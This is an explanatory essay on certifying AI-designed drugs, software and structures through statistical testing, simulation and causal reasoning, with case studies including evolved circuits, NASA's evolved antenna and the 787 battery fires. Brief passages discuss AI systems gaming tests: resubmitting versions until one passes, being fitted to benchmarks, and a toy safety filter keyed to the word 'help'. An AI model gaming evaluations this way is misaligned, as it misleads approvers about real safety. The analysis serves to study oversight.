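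Under the safe theorem, an engineer might be able to show that a superhuman steel frame won't collapse under its listed loads, but might still not be allowed to seal it. Under the European advice, a thorough check of the forces might count as sufficient understanding. In North Carolina, it depends on whether the engineer has to reproduce the calculation or the design itself. Ordinary software could reproduce the calculation. But if the engineer has to reproduce the design, no engineer could legitimately seal a structure that only an AI could have devised, however strong the evidence that it would stand.

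## How much can testing alone show?

An approver who can't follow how a design works can still treat it as a closed box, run it many times and count the failures. Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance of failure, p, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A design that fails often could produce a long clean record only by luck. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck when its chance falls to 5%, so they look for the failure rate at which

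(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If nothing goes wrong in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% upper bound is about 4.6/n.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has liver failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be much lower or even zero, and the trial can't show which. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups, so if only 300 of the patients were over 75, the bound for that age group is 1 in 100. Researchers also use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a 1,250-patient study of an inhaled painkiller, large enough to put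 the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred.

For software that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours, the rule requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one machine 342,000 years. The steel beam in the office floor has a target of 1 failure in 14,000 over 50 years, so about 42,000 copies would all have to stand for 50 years.

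### Why 1 in 1,000 is sometimes enough

Whether a bound is useful depends partly on how often people will use the design. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, calculated the chance that each of three kinds of system would complete its service life without a failure, at different failure rates per use.

| System | Uses over its lifetime | Chance of no failure at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10 million | At 1 in a billion |
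|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown system | 60 | 94% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system in 400 airliners | 3.6 million | About 0% | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | About 0% | About 0% | 5% |

Regulators accept a bound of 1 in 1,000 for drugs mainly because the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. The number of uses can't explain it, since a successful drug may have a million users. In the ISIS-2 trial, aspirin prevented about 24 deaths for every 1,000 heart patients. If a drug that effective also had an undetected side effect that killed 1 patient in 1,000, it would still save far more people than it killed. The same bound would be much less reassuring for a headache pill.

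New flight software that failed catastrophically once in 1,000 hours would, on average, destroy an airplane that flies 3,000 hours a year in about four months. Passengers would gain almost nothing from it, since they could have flown with the old software. Levy and Perl, who propose certifying AI systems by an upper bound on their failure rate, treat the acceptable rate as a decision for society, like a speed limit. Once that rate is chosen, statisticians can work out how much testing is needed to show that a system meets it.

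### A million years for one copy

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software with a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a laboratory would have to wait to see one failure, depending on how many copies it ran at once.

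| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are minimum figures, because a test that stops at a single failure gives a very rough estimate. Butler and Finelli added that fault-tolerant flight systems cost so much that a laboratory could rarely afford to test more than 10.

Developers fix each fault they find, so the program improves during the test. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement and extend it to try to estimate the final failure rate without waiting to observe it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters.

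A flight-control program that takes 10 inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in 10 hours, so to meet the target it can fail on only about 3 in every million billion inputs. According to the curve, the program would reach that failure rate after 23 repairs. But testers can't repair a fault until they find it, and the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the measured range.

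### Testing again after a repair

Closed-box testing works much better when the reliability target is modest. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system with no software. The company that ran the reactor could simulate realistic emergencies, and 4,603 of these without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software met this target.

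Littlewood and Wright calculated how much more testing software should have to pass if it fails partway through a test and engineers fix the fault. They found that restarting the same test may be too lenient, because an early failure suggests that the software is poor. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version should have to pass another 5,635. If it fails on the 4,602nd, another 2,033 would be enough. Even these figures assume that the repair doesn't introduce a new fault.

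They also pointed out that any software will eventually pass if its developer can repeat the test often enough. This matters more when an AI can produce a new version in minutes. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the test. If an AI submits 100 such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. So an approver needs to know how many versions failed before one passed. That is part of the software's provenance, which closed-box testing can't reveal.

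### When faster testing helps

Testers don't always have to run a system at the speed of real life. The expected time to the first failure is

(time to test one input × inputs per mission) ÷ chance of failure per mission

A system that handles few inputs therefore needs less testing, provided each test is quick. Butler and Finelli assumed that testing an input takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives 10 inputs a second then needs 1.14 million years of testing, as before. The time falls to 1,900 years at one input a minute, 32 years at one an hour, about 16 months at one a day, and 16 days at one a month.

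This doesn't help with flight control, which needs at least 10 inputs a second. Slower systems usually do more computing for each input, which takes up some of the time saved. The tester also has to decide whether each output is correct, and that can take much longer than producing it.

### Starting from a belief

A 95% bound means that a design with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the design has a 95% chance of being good enough. To work out how likely that is, an approver has to start with some belief about the design and update it with the test results.

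Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little confidence a failure-free record justifies for someone who starts with no strong belief about a program's reliability. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is about n/(n + m). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for 1,000 more. To be 99% sure that a fleet will complete a working life of 10 million hours without a failure, an approver would first need to see nearly a billion failure-free hours.

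An approver with good reason to trust a design can accept a shorter test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they are at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

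Now suppose the engineers are already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues make the most cautious assumption about the other 10%, which is that the cars are then only slightly worse than human drivers, because that would be the hardest problem to detect. The odds that the cars are safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. The distance needed is roughly

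ln(odds needed ÷ odds at the start) ÷ death rate per mile

The odds have to rise by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If the engineers were only 10% sure, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. A weak belief therefore makes the test longer than the rule of three requires.

By the same calculation, an approver who is 90% sure that a flight program has no dangerous faults needs about 750 million hours (85,000 years) of running without failure to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours. At this level of reliability, the approver must have almost all of that confidence before the test begins.

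Even a very strong belief leaves a risk that it is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an approver who is 99% sure that a new system's chance of an accident is at most one in a billion each time it is used. If the approver is wrong, the chance might be as high as 1 in 1,000. The overall risk could then be

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

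Almost all of this comes from the second term, so a stronger claim than one in a billion would barely reduce it. Testing can help by putting a bound on how bad the system might be. If tests showed that the worst plausible figure was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 10 million. A later paper, *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025), recommends gathering evidence for such modest fallback claims alongside the main one.

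Some faults are so severe that even a little testing would reveal them. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test would have shown that something was wrong.

### Where the belief could come from

Most of the usual reasons for trusting a design before testing it depend on someone understanding it. Bertolino and Strigini think a claim that software is perfect can be plausible if the program is extremely simple and engineers have checked it with great care, or if a formal proof rules out a particular kind of failure. In avionics, this trust comes mainly from evidence about the development process. The avionics guidelines, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, omit guidance on certain methods for predicting software reliability because those available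 "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed."

But it isn't clear how much confidence a good process justifies either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that after two decades hardly anyone had collected the data needed to judge this, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

For a superhuman design, an approver might rely on the record of the AI that produced it. The rule of three applies here too, with each earlier design counting as one trial. If 30 designs have all turned out to be free of dangerous faults, the approver can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10 of the AI's designs have one. Lowering that figure to 1 in 100 would take 300 fault-free designs. Each would need to have been in service long enough for its faults to appear, which for the rarest faults could mean the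 whole life of a fleet. By then the developer would probably have replaced the AI several times. A superhuman design may also have little in common with the earlier ones, especially if they were easier.

A simple safety system around the design is a more practical source of confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could come partly from a backup that only has to bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could understand and verify this backup using ordinary methods, even if nobody could explain how the car drives. The backup would help only with dangers it can detect and prevent, so somebody still has to understand the hazards.

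### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas are valid only if the trials resemble real use, the design stays the same and the testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, say that inputs must occur in the test exactly as often as they will in use. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs turns on. If that combination never came up in the old application but occasionally does in the new one, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

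The trials also have to be independent. A thousand test landings during one dry week are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence about landing in the rain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make the conclusions dangerously optimistic.

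An update can undo much of the testing. Suppose a self-driving car has completed its 69 million miles and the developer then releases a new version. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the engineers are 99% sure the new version is at least as safe, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. That is more than the original car needed, because the engineers' strong belief in safety was about the old version and they have only a weaker belief about the new one.

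The testers also need a reliable test oracle, meaning a way to recognize failures. An oracle that misses half of the failures at random only doubles the bound on the failure rate, from 3/n to 6/n, but if it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of trials can bound the rate of that kind. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long.

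Even with full records, it can be hard to tell whether a system failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the monitor may have prevented a crash or may have braked for no reason. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked. Salako and Muhammad also show that if the records don't distinguish needless braking from a failure to brake, assessors can reach overconfident conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

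None of these assumptions requires anyone to understand how the design works. Testers can measure how far an airplane rolls after landing without knowing how the spoiler software shortened the distance. But they need to know which results count as failures, and they need a reason to think that the test inputs match those the design will receive in use.

### Billions of simulated hours

The figure of 342,000 years is for one machine running at normal speed. If a company could simulate flights 1,000 times faster than real life on 10,000 computers, it would complete 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. AI agents could write the scenarios, run them and sort through the results. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster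 and cheaper computers made very long tests feasible. They reject a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing can show, and say the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy.

That doubt can easily be larger than the failure rate. Suppose simulated flights show that a program fails at most once in a billion hours, and the approver is 99.9% sure that the simulator includes everything that matters. If something is missing, the program might fail once in 100,000 hours. By the reasoning of Bishop and colleagues, the overall rate could be about 11 failures per billion hours, or 11 times the target. More simulated hours wouldn't reduce this figure. The approver would need more confidence in the simulator, but engineers can compare it with reality only over the hours that real airplanes have flown. A condition too rare to have appeared in those hours will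 be in the simulator only if somebody thought to include it.

Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS were misleading because they left out the false warnings that a failed sensor would cause. Even a billion hours of simulated flight would probably have made the airplane look safe if the simulation had the same omission and the simulated pilots responded within seconds, as Boeing expected.

Testers can also save time by concentrating on dangerous conditions. If all of a program's failures happen on landings in heavy rain and a strong crosswind, and 1 landing in 10,000 has those conditions, they can test only those landings and divide the failure rate they find by 10,000. To do this, they need to know how common such landings are and that the program doesn't fail in other conditions. For ordinary software, engineers can often judge the second point from how the program works. For a superhuman program,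 they would have to guess or rely on an AI to search for the dangerous conditions, and if the search found no failures in other conditions, they still wouldn't know the failure rate there.

Simulation is least useful for drugs, because a simulated patient contains only the biology that its programmers know. Before the TGN1412 trial, TeGenero assumed that human T cells would respond to the drug like those of monkeys. A simulation built on the same assumption could have included 3 billion volunteers and shown no reaction in any of them.

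## Why should a test result hold outside the test?

Trials never exactly match real use, no matter how many a design passes. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators therefore need a causal theory, meaning an account of causes and effects that connects what testers observe to what will happen later.

One of their examples is the crash test. American regulators crash cars at 35 miles an hour and don't need to repeat the test at every lower speed. A car that hits a wall more slowly decelerates less, so by Newton's second law, F = m × a, the force on it is smaller. A car that protects its passengers at 35 miles an hour should therefore protect them at 25.

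Their other example is dosing by weight:

dose = patient's weight × dose per kilogram

At a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram, a 60-kilogram patient gets 300 milligrams and an 80-kilogram patient gets 400. Researchers who think weight affects how the body handles a drug will include patients of many weights in the trial. They can then use the results from people of similar weight to predict how the drug will affect a future patient.

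They argue that no such theory exists for deep learning models. They imagine a regulator who checks whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. Every dangerous request on the regulator's short list happens to contain the word "help", and no safe request does. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" would get a perfect score but would give bomb-making instructions to a child who left the word out. Because nobody knows which features of a request the model responds to, nobody can choose test requests that represent all the others.

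### What sampling can do without a theory

The two examples show that a correct theory can still give a wrong prediction. Newton's law applies to the whole car, but a slower crash was not safer for every passenger, because early airbags inflated hard enough to kill a child or a small adult sitting close to them. American safety officials attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, most of them in older models. Dosing by weight failed similarly in the 1950s, when doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Some babies died because their livers could not yet break the drug down, which no adjustment for weight would have revealed.

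Testers can also justify some predictions without a causal theory. If investigators picked 1,000 patients at random from everyone with a disease, they could use statistics alone to estimate the drug's average effect in the rest. Similarly, suppose a regulator tested the toy on 3,000 requests picked at random from those that children really make, kept them secret from the developer, and saw no failures. The regulator could then use the rule of three to bound the failure rate for such requests at about 1 in 1,000, however the model worked.

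Stanovsky and colleagues reply to a version of this objection. They say that developers adjust a model until it passes a benchmark, and the model ends up fitted to the benchmark's accidental features. That is a good reason to use fresh requests for every test, but not to reject sampling. They also say that without a causal theory nobody can be certain about a model "to any extent." That is too strong, though they are right about requests unlike any in the sample, such as those from someone trying to trick the toy.

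Real drug trials fall somewhere in between, because investigators recruit volunteers and exclude many patients. In 1999 the RALES trial showed that the drug spironolactone cut deaths among people with severe heart failure from 46% to 35% over about two years. Doctors began prescribing it much more widely. Juurlink and colleagues reported in 2004 that in Ontario, hospital admissions for dangerously high potassium then rose among older heart-failure patients, from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001. The trial had excluded people with poor kidney function, and its doctors had checked patients' blood often. A later Scottish study found no such rise, probably because doctors there monitored patients more closely.

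Pharmacologists already knew that spironolactone makes the kidneys retain potassium, so they could have identified the patients most at risk. They could not have done this from the trial result alone, because the trial did not include those patients.

When a trial does include the relevant groups, statisticians can correct for a different mix of patients. Suppose a drug prevents 40 deaths per 1,000 patients under 75 and 10 per 1,000 older patients. In a trial where 80% of patients are under 75, the average benefit is

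0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 deaths prevented per 1,000

In a hospital where only 30% are under 75, it would be

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 deaths prevented per 1,000

The correction requires knowing that age matters and that nothing else important differs between the trial and the hospital, but it doesn't require knowing how the drug works. It can't predict the effects of a dose that nobody took, or effects that appear after the trial has ended.

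Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulators need only the best causal theory available, and that approved drugs sometimes have side effects nobody can explain. With these concessions, their position is more reasonable and fits even lithium, whose mechanism is unknown. Psychiatrists know that the kidneys remove lithium and that dehydration and some common painkillers raise its level in the blood, so they can identify many of the patients for whom the usual dose would be dangerous. An approver can often manage with a theory like this, which covers the differences between test and use but not what produces the benefit.

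### Patients, programs and bridges

*Beyond Benchmarks* is about deep learning models themselves, and only part of its argument applies to a molecule or bridge that a model has designed. Its proposed remedy, having a human operator oversee every high-risk use, has no equivalent for a pill. Lohn illustrates the difference with automatic braking. The designer of ordinary braking software decides in advance how the car will respond to its sensors, and reviewers can check those decisions before anyone drives it. With a learned model, people may not find out how it responds to a new situation until a car encounters that situation on the road.

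Whether a test result holds outside the test depends on how many different conditions the design will meet, and whether a small change in conditions can greatly change how it behaves. Fixing the design in advance matters less and is not enough on its own, since even a neural network is fixed once it stops learning. Drug, avionics and structural certification differ a good deal in the conditions their designs meet and how sensitive those designs are to change.

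A drug is the same molecule for every patient, but patients' bodies vary enormously. If a superhuman AI designed the molecule, trial results would predict its effects in similar patients almost as well as they do for a drug designed by people, as long as the dose and length of treatment stayed close to those in the trial. Doctors would have much more trouble predicting which patients unlike those in the trial it might harm.

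A program behaves identically whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, so avionics engineers can repeat a test exactly. They can't try every input, so they divide inputs into ranges that the code treats alike. In the spoiler software, the code would follow the same branch for wheel speeds of 80 and 81 knots, and one test could cover both. Engineers can justify this because they have read the code. Otherwise, a correct result at 80 knots would give them little reason to expect one at 81.

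Time can be such an input. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 left powered on for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, because a counter in the software for its generators would overflow. The counter probably stored hundredths of a second as a signed 32-bit integer, which overflows after 2³¹ of them, or 248.6 days. A 247-day test would have missed the fault, but a programmer who noticed the counter could have predicted the failure almost to the hour. A superhuman program might contain many such limits in a form that no reader would recognize.

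For structures, engineers can use mechanics to relate test results to the finished design, even when the two differ greatly in size. Suppose they test a 1/50-scale model of a floating wind-turbine foundation in a wave tank. A 15-meter wave at sea becomes a 30-centimeter wave in the tank. To keep gravity and the motion of the water in the right proportion, they must divide times by the square root of 50, so a wave that takes 12 seconds to pass at sea should take 1.7 seconds in the tank. They know that drag from the water's viscosity will then be out of proportion, and they correct for it separately.

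None of this depends on why the designer chose the foundation's shape, so it would apply equally to a structure designed by a superhuman AI. But it covers only the effects that the engineers thought to scale. For example, a model of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge that couldn't twist would not have shown the twisting that destroyed the bridge.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Engineers have some experience with designs that no person worked out. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a program that imitates natural selection to design an electronic circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The program chose 1,800 settings, which determined what each component in a 10-by-10 block did and how it connected to its neighbors. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock to time them.

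The program in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) started with 50 random circuits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored how clearly the circuit's output separated them. It then bred 50 new circuits from the better ones, with occasional random changes. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

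That circuit used only 32 of the 100 components. Several of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, but when Thompson held them at a constant value, the circuit performed worse. Each component was designed to act as a digital switch, and a digital description of the circuit would have left these effects out. The selection program had no such description, so it kept whatever worked on that piece of silicon, possibly including interference through the power supply.

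The circuit therefore worked less well outside the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it did worse on a second chip of the same model. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. The tests had not ruled out a circuit that worked only on one chip in one laboratory, although nobody had asked for one.

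Later analysis explained much of the circuit but not how it measured time. The circuit was completely inactive during each pulse of the tone, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, its output correctly reflected how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The analysts suspected that an electrical charge was slowly building up or leaking away somewhere, but could not find it. They did establish that every pulse reset the whole circuit to the same state, so errors were very unlikely to accumulate over months of use. This gave them good reason to trust the circuit over long periods even though they didn't understand its timing, but no reason to trust it on another chip.

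Thompson proposed to solve the problem by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This should work for the conditions that somebody thinks to vary. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, found in 2004 that such conditions are easy to overlook. Working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, they evolved simple logic gates that passed the usual tests and then failed in ways a human design rarely would:

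- One gate gave correct answers when its inputs changed in the tested order, but responded very slowly to other sequences.
- Another worked when signals changed within millionths of a second, but gave wrong answers when they changed over seconds.
- A third worked alone, but its output weakened when it had to drive a copy of itself.

Engineers don't usually test for these faults because the standard circuits they build with don't have them. The ordinary test suite was adequate only for designs that people would make. Anyone approving an AI-made design should worry that their existing tests may depend on unwritten habits of human designers.

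After Stoica and colleagues added the missing tests, they evolved a new gate that switches between two logic functions when the supply voltage changes. In simulation, it worked from −20°C to 200°C. They then had it manufactured, and its behavior closely matched the simulation.

### An antenna that flew

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites on March 22, 2006, with antennas designed by a similar process. The antenna is a short piece of wire with several odd bends. Its developers, Linden, Hornby and colleagues, call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

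The mission's requirements for the antenna were short and almost entirely numerical. It had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimeters high and wide, and reflect very little power back into the radio at two specified frequencies. In every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

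While the first evolved antenna was being qualified for flight, a change of launch plans put the satellites into a much lower orbit, where they also needed a usable signal within 40 degrees of the axis. The first design had four identical arms and sent no signal straight ahead, so the developers changed the scoring and the permitted shapes and ran the search again. They had a new prototype within a month. Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves, confirmed that it met the requirements. According to Tech Briefs, engineers then built and installed flight-qualified versions.

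On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, and a pair of evolved ones reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

Probably nobody could say why each bend is where it is, but engineers had good reasons to think that the measurements would hold in orbit. The electromagnetic laws that relate a wire's shape to its signal are the same in the chamber and in space. The signal from an antenna only a few wavelengths across also can't change sharply between nearby directions, so measurements taken every few degrees are unlikely to miss much. A wire has no hidden states or memory. Engineers could test separately whether it would survive the vibration of launch, as they would for any other part.

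The consequences of a mistake were also limited. A bad antenna might have cut off contact with a small research satellite, but it wouldn't have killed anyone.

More recently, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton used AI to design parts of wireless chips (*Nature Communications*, December 2024). Engineers normally build these parts from shapes such as coils and straight lines. The Princeton system instead fills a small grid with patches of metal in almost any pattern. A neural network estimates how each pattern will affect radio signals, much faster than a full simulation could. A search program then uses those estimates to find a pattern with the desired properties. Sengupta, who led the research, has said that people can't really understand the resulting shapes, even though the shapes can perform better than conventional ones.

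The researchers checked the neural network's choices with a conventional simulation based on the equations of electromagnetism, then had chips manufactured and measured them, so they didn't have to trust the network. The chips were research prototypes, but regulators already approve radio equipment largely by measuring what it emits, and they could probably treat a product containing such a chip the same way.

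The searches that produced the antenna and the wireless chips used a reliable physical theory to judge candidates, and measurements of the finished parts agreed with that theory. Thompson's search used no theory and could exploit anything in the chip. A superhuman bridge would probably be like the antenna, because its designer would use established mechanics. A superhuman drug might be more like Thompson's circuit. If an AI chose molecules by their results in living cells, it could exploit features of those cells that nobody has identified. Patients might lack those features or have others, and researchers might discover this only when someone took the drug, as with TGN1412.

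### Special conditions for new technology

If the FAA finds that its rules lack adequate safety standards for an aircraft because of a "novel" or "unusual" design feature, it writes special conditions. These are extra requirements intended to make that aircraft as safe as the ordinary rules would. FAA staff first describe the problem in an issue paper, with the manufacturer's full participation. They then publish proposed conditions and issue a final version, which becomes part of the basis for certification.

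The Boeing 787 went through this procedure for its lithium-ion batteries. According to the NTSB's investigation report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it planned to use them. The existing rules didn't cover several ways these batteries could fail. In its issue paper, the FAA noted that they were much more likely than older types to go into thermal runaway, in which a cell's temperature and pressure keep rising by themselves. In 2007 it issued nine special conditions, one of which required the design to prevent thermal runaway. The FAA had therefore identified the right hazard before it approved the airplane in 2011.

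On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in an empty 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery failed. Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (release gas or smoke) about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, so the observed rate was about once in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to measure a rate precisely, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of seeing two so soon would have been well below 1 in 10,000.

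#### Fourteen thousand cells on the ground

The prediction came from GS Yuasa, the battery manufacturer, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use without a failure. The arithmetic could easily have been sound. If those cells had run continuously for two years, they would have logged about 245 million hours. By the rule of three, that would limit the failure rate of an eight-cell battery to about 1 in 10 million hours.

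But the industrial cells weren't on airplanes, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cells would be used or of the conditions around them. Changes in altitude, for example, put stresses on the airplane's cells that the industrial ones never experienced. The investigators accepted the statistical method as normal practice for parts under similar stress, but criticized Boeing and its suppliers for not showing that the stress was similar.

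#### One nail and a missing ground wire

Boeing knew that a short circuit inside a cell could make that cell overheat, but it made a second, more dangerous assumption that the other seven would not overheat too. It therefore concluded that an internal short circuit could produce smoke but not fire. Boeing thought only overcharging could cause a fire, so it built strong protection against overcharging.

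The main evidence was a November 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a prototype battery. The cell released smoke, and the neighboring cells got warmer but did not vent. After the 2013 incidents, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

| Nail test | Temperature | Case electrically grounded, as on the airplane? | Did the runaway spread? |
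|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |
| American investigators | 70°C | No | Yes |

The original result was correct, and the Japanese investigators reproduced it under similar conditions. But it didn't hold for a battery installed as it was on the 787, or for one at its maximum operating temperature of 70°C. GS Yuasa had tested at a temperature typical of the battery's compartment in flight, and nobody had shown that the temperature and the ground connection didn't matter.

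Other tests seemed to support the assumption. In 2009 a battery accidentally received too much current during a test and one cell vented, again without affecting the rest. In the official abuse tests, no cell went into thermal runaway, so those tests couldn't show whether it would spread. A Boeing representative cited this evidence at a hearing in 2013. The NTSB considered it insufficient because none of the tests had covered the conditions that make a runaway spread.

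Boeing's safety assessment didn't state the assumption, and neither Boeing's reviewers nor the FAA's noticed the omission. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers discuss their key assumptions with the FAA while planning certification, and trace each one to the special condition it affects. It also asked the FAA to require a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway under the worst conditions, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. When a technology is new, the NTSB wanted the FAA to bring in independent experts early.

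These recommendations would suit a superhuman design well, because people following them examine the differences between test and use before they examine the mechanism. A manufacturer could list every way its test differed from service and, for each difference, either explain why it was harmless or run a further test to find out. For a superhuman design, the manufacturer often couldn't explain why and would have to run the test.

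Investigators never found out what caused the short circuit in Boston. Boeing made short circuits less likely, added insulation between the cells, and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries heat and gas out of the airplane. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013, about three months after grounding the fleet. It could do so without knowing the cause because the enclosure was meant to protect the airplane even if every cell failed. Engineers could design the enclosure because they knew how much heat and gas eight cells could produce. They could contain a battery designed by a superhuman AI in the same way if they could measure its worst failure, but an enclosure would not protect the airplane from a mistake by a flight-control program that such an AI wrote.

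## Is checking a design easier than making it?

Almost anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, even one that took an expert an hour to solve. If designs were as easy to check, people could safely approve drugs, programs and bridges they could never have invented, and it wouldn't matter much that the designer was more capable than they were.

Whether checking is easier depends on the task, as the AI researcher Jason Wei illustrates in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

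Checking a drug can take longer than designing it. Insilico needed about 18 months to get from a target to the molecule rentosertib, and the Phase 3 trial will take about three years to show whether it works. A steel frame that comes with a list of its internal forces is easier to check than to design, because a reviewer can add up the forces at each joint to check that they balance. Programs are somewhere in between. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it.

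Checking a website like Instagram, one of Wei's easy cases, is harder than it looks. Engineers need years to build such a site, and Wei says any layperson can quickly tell whether it is working properly. But a layperson can see that the photos load, not whether the site is leaking passwords.

Wei also argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law". If he is right, AI designers will improve fastest in fields with good automated tests. These AI designers will also have had a lot of practice at passing tests like the ones an approver would use.

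### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether checking a design is easier than making it. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that people couldn't check the output of an AI powerful enough to change the world. He argued that the output would be valuable because the AI knew things people didn't, so people couldn't work out all of its consequences from their own knowledge. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they were in that field. He compared this to showing the plans of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who couldn't tell from them why the air would come out cold.

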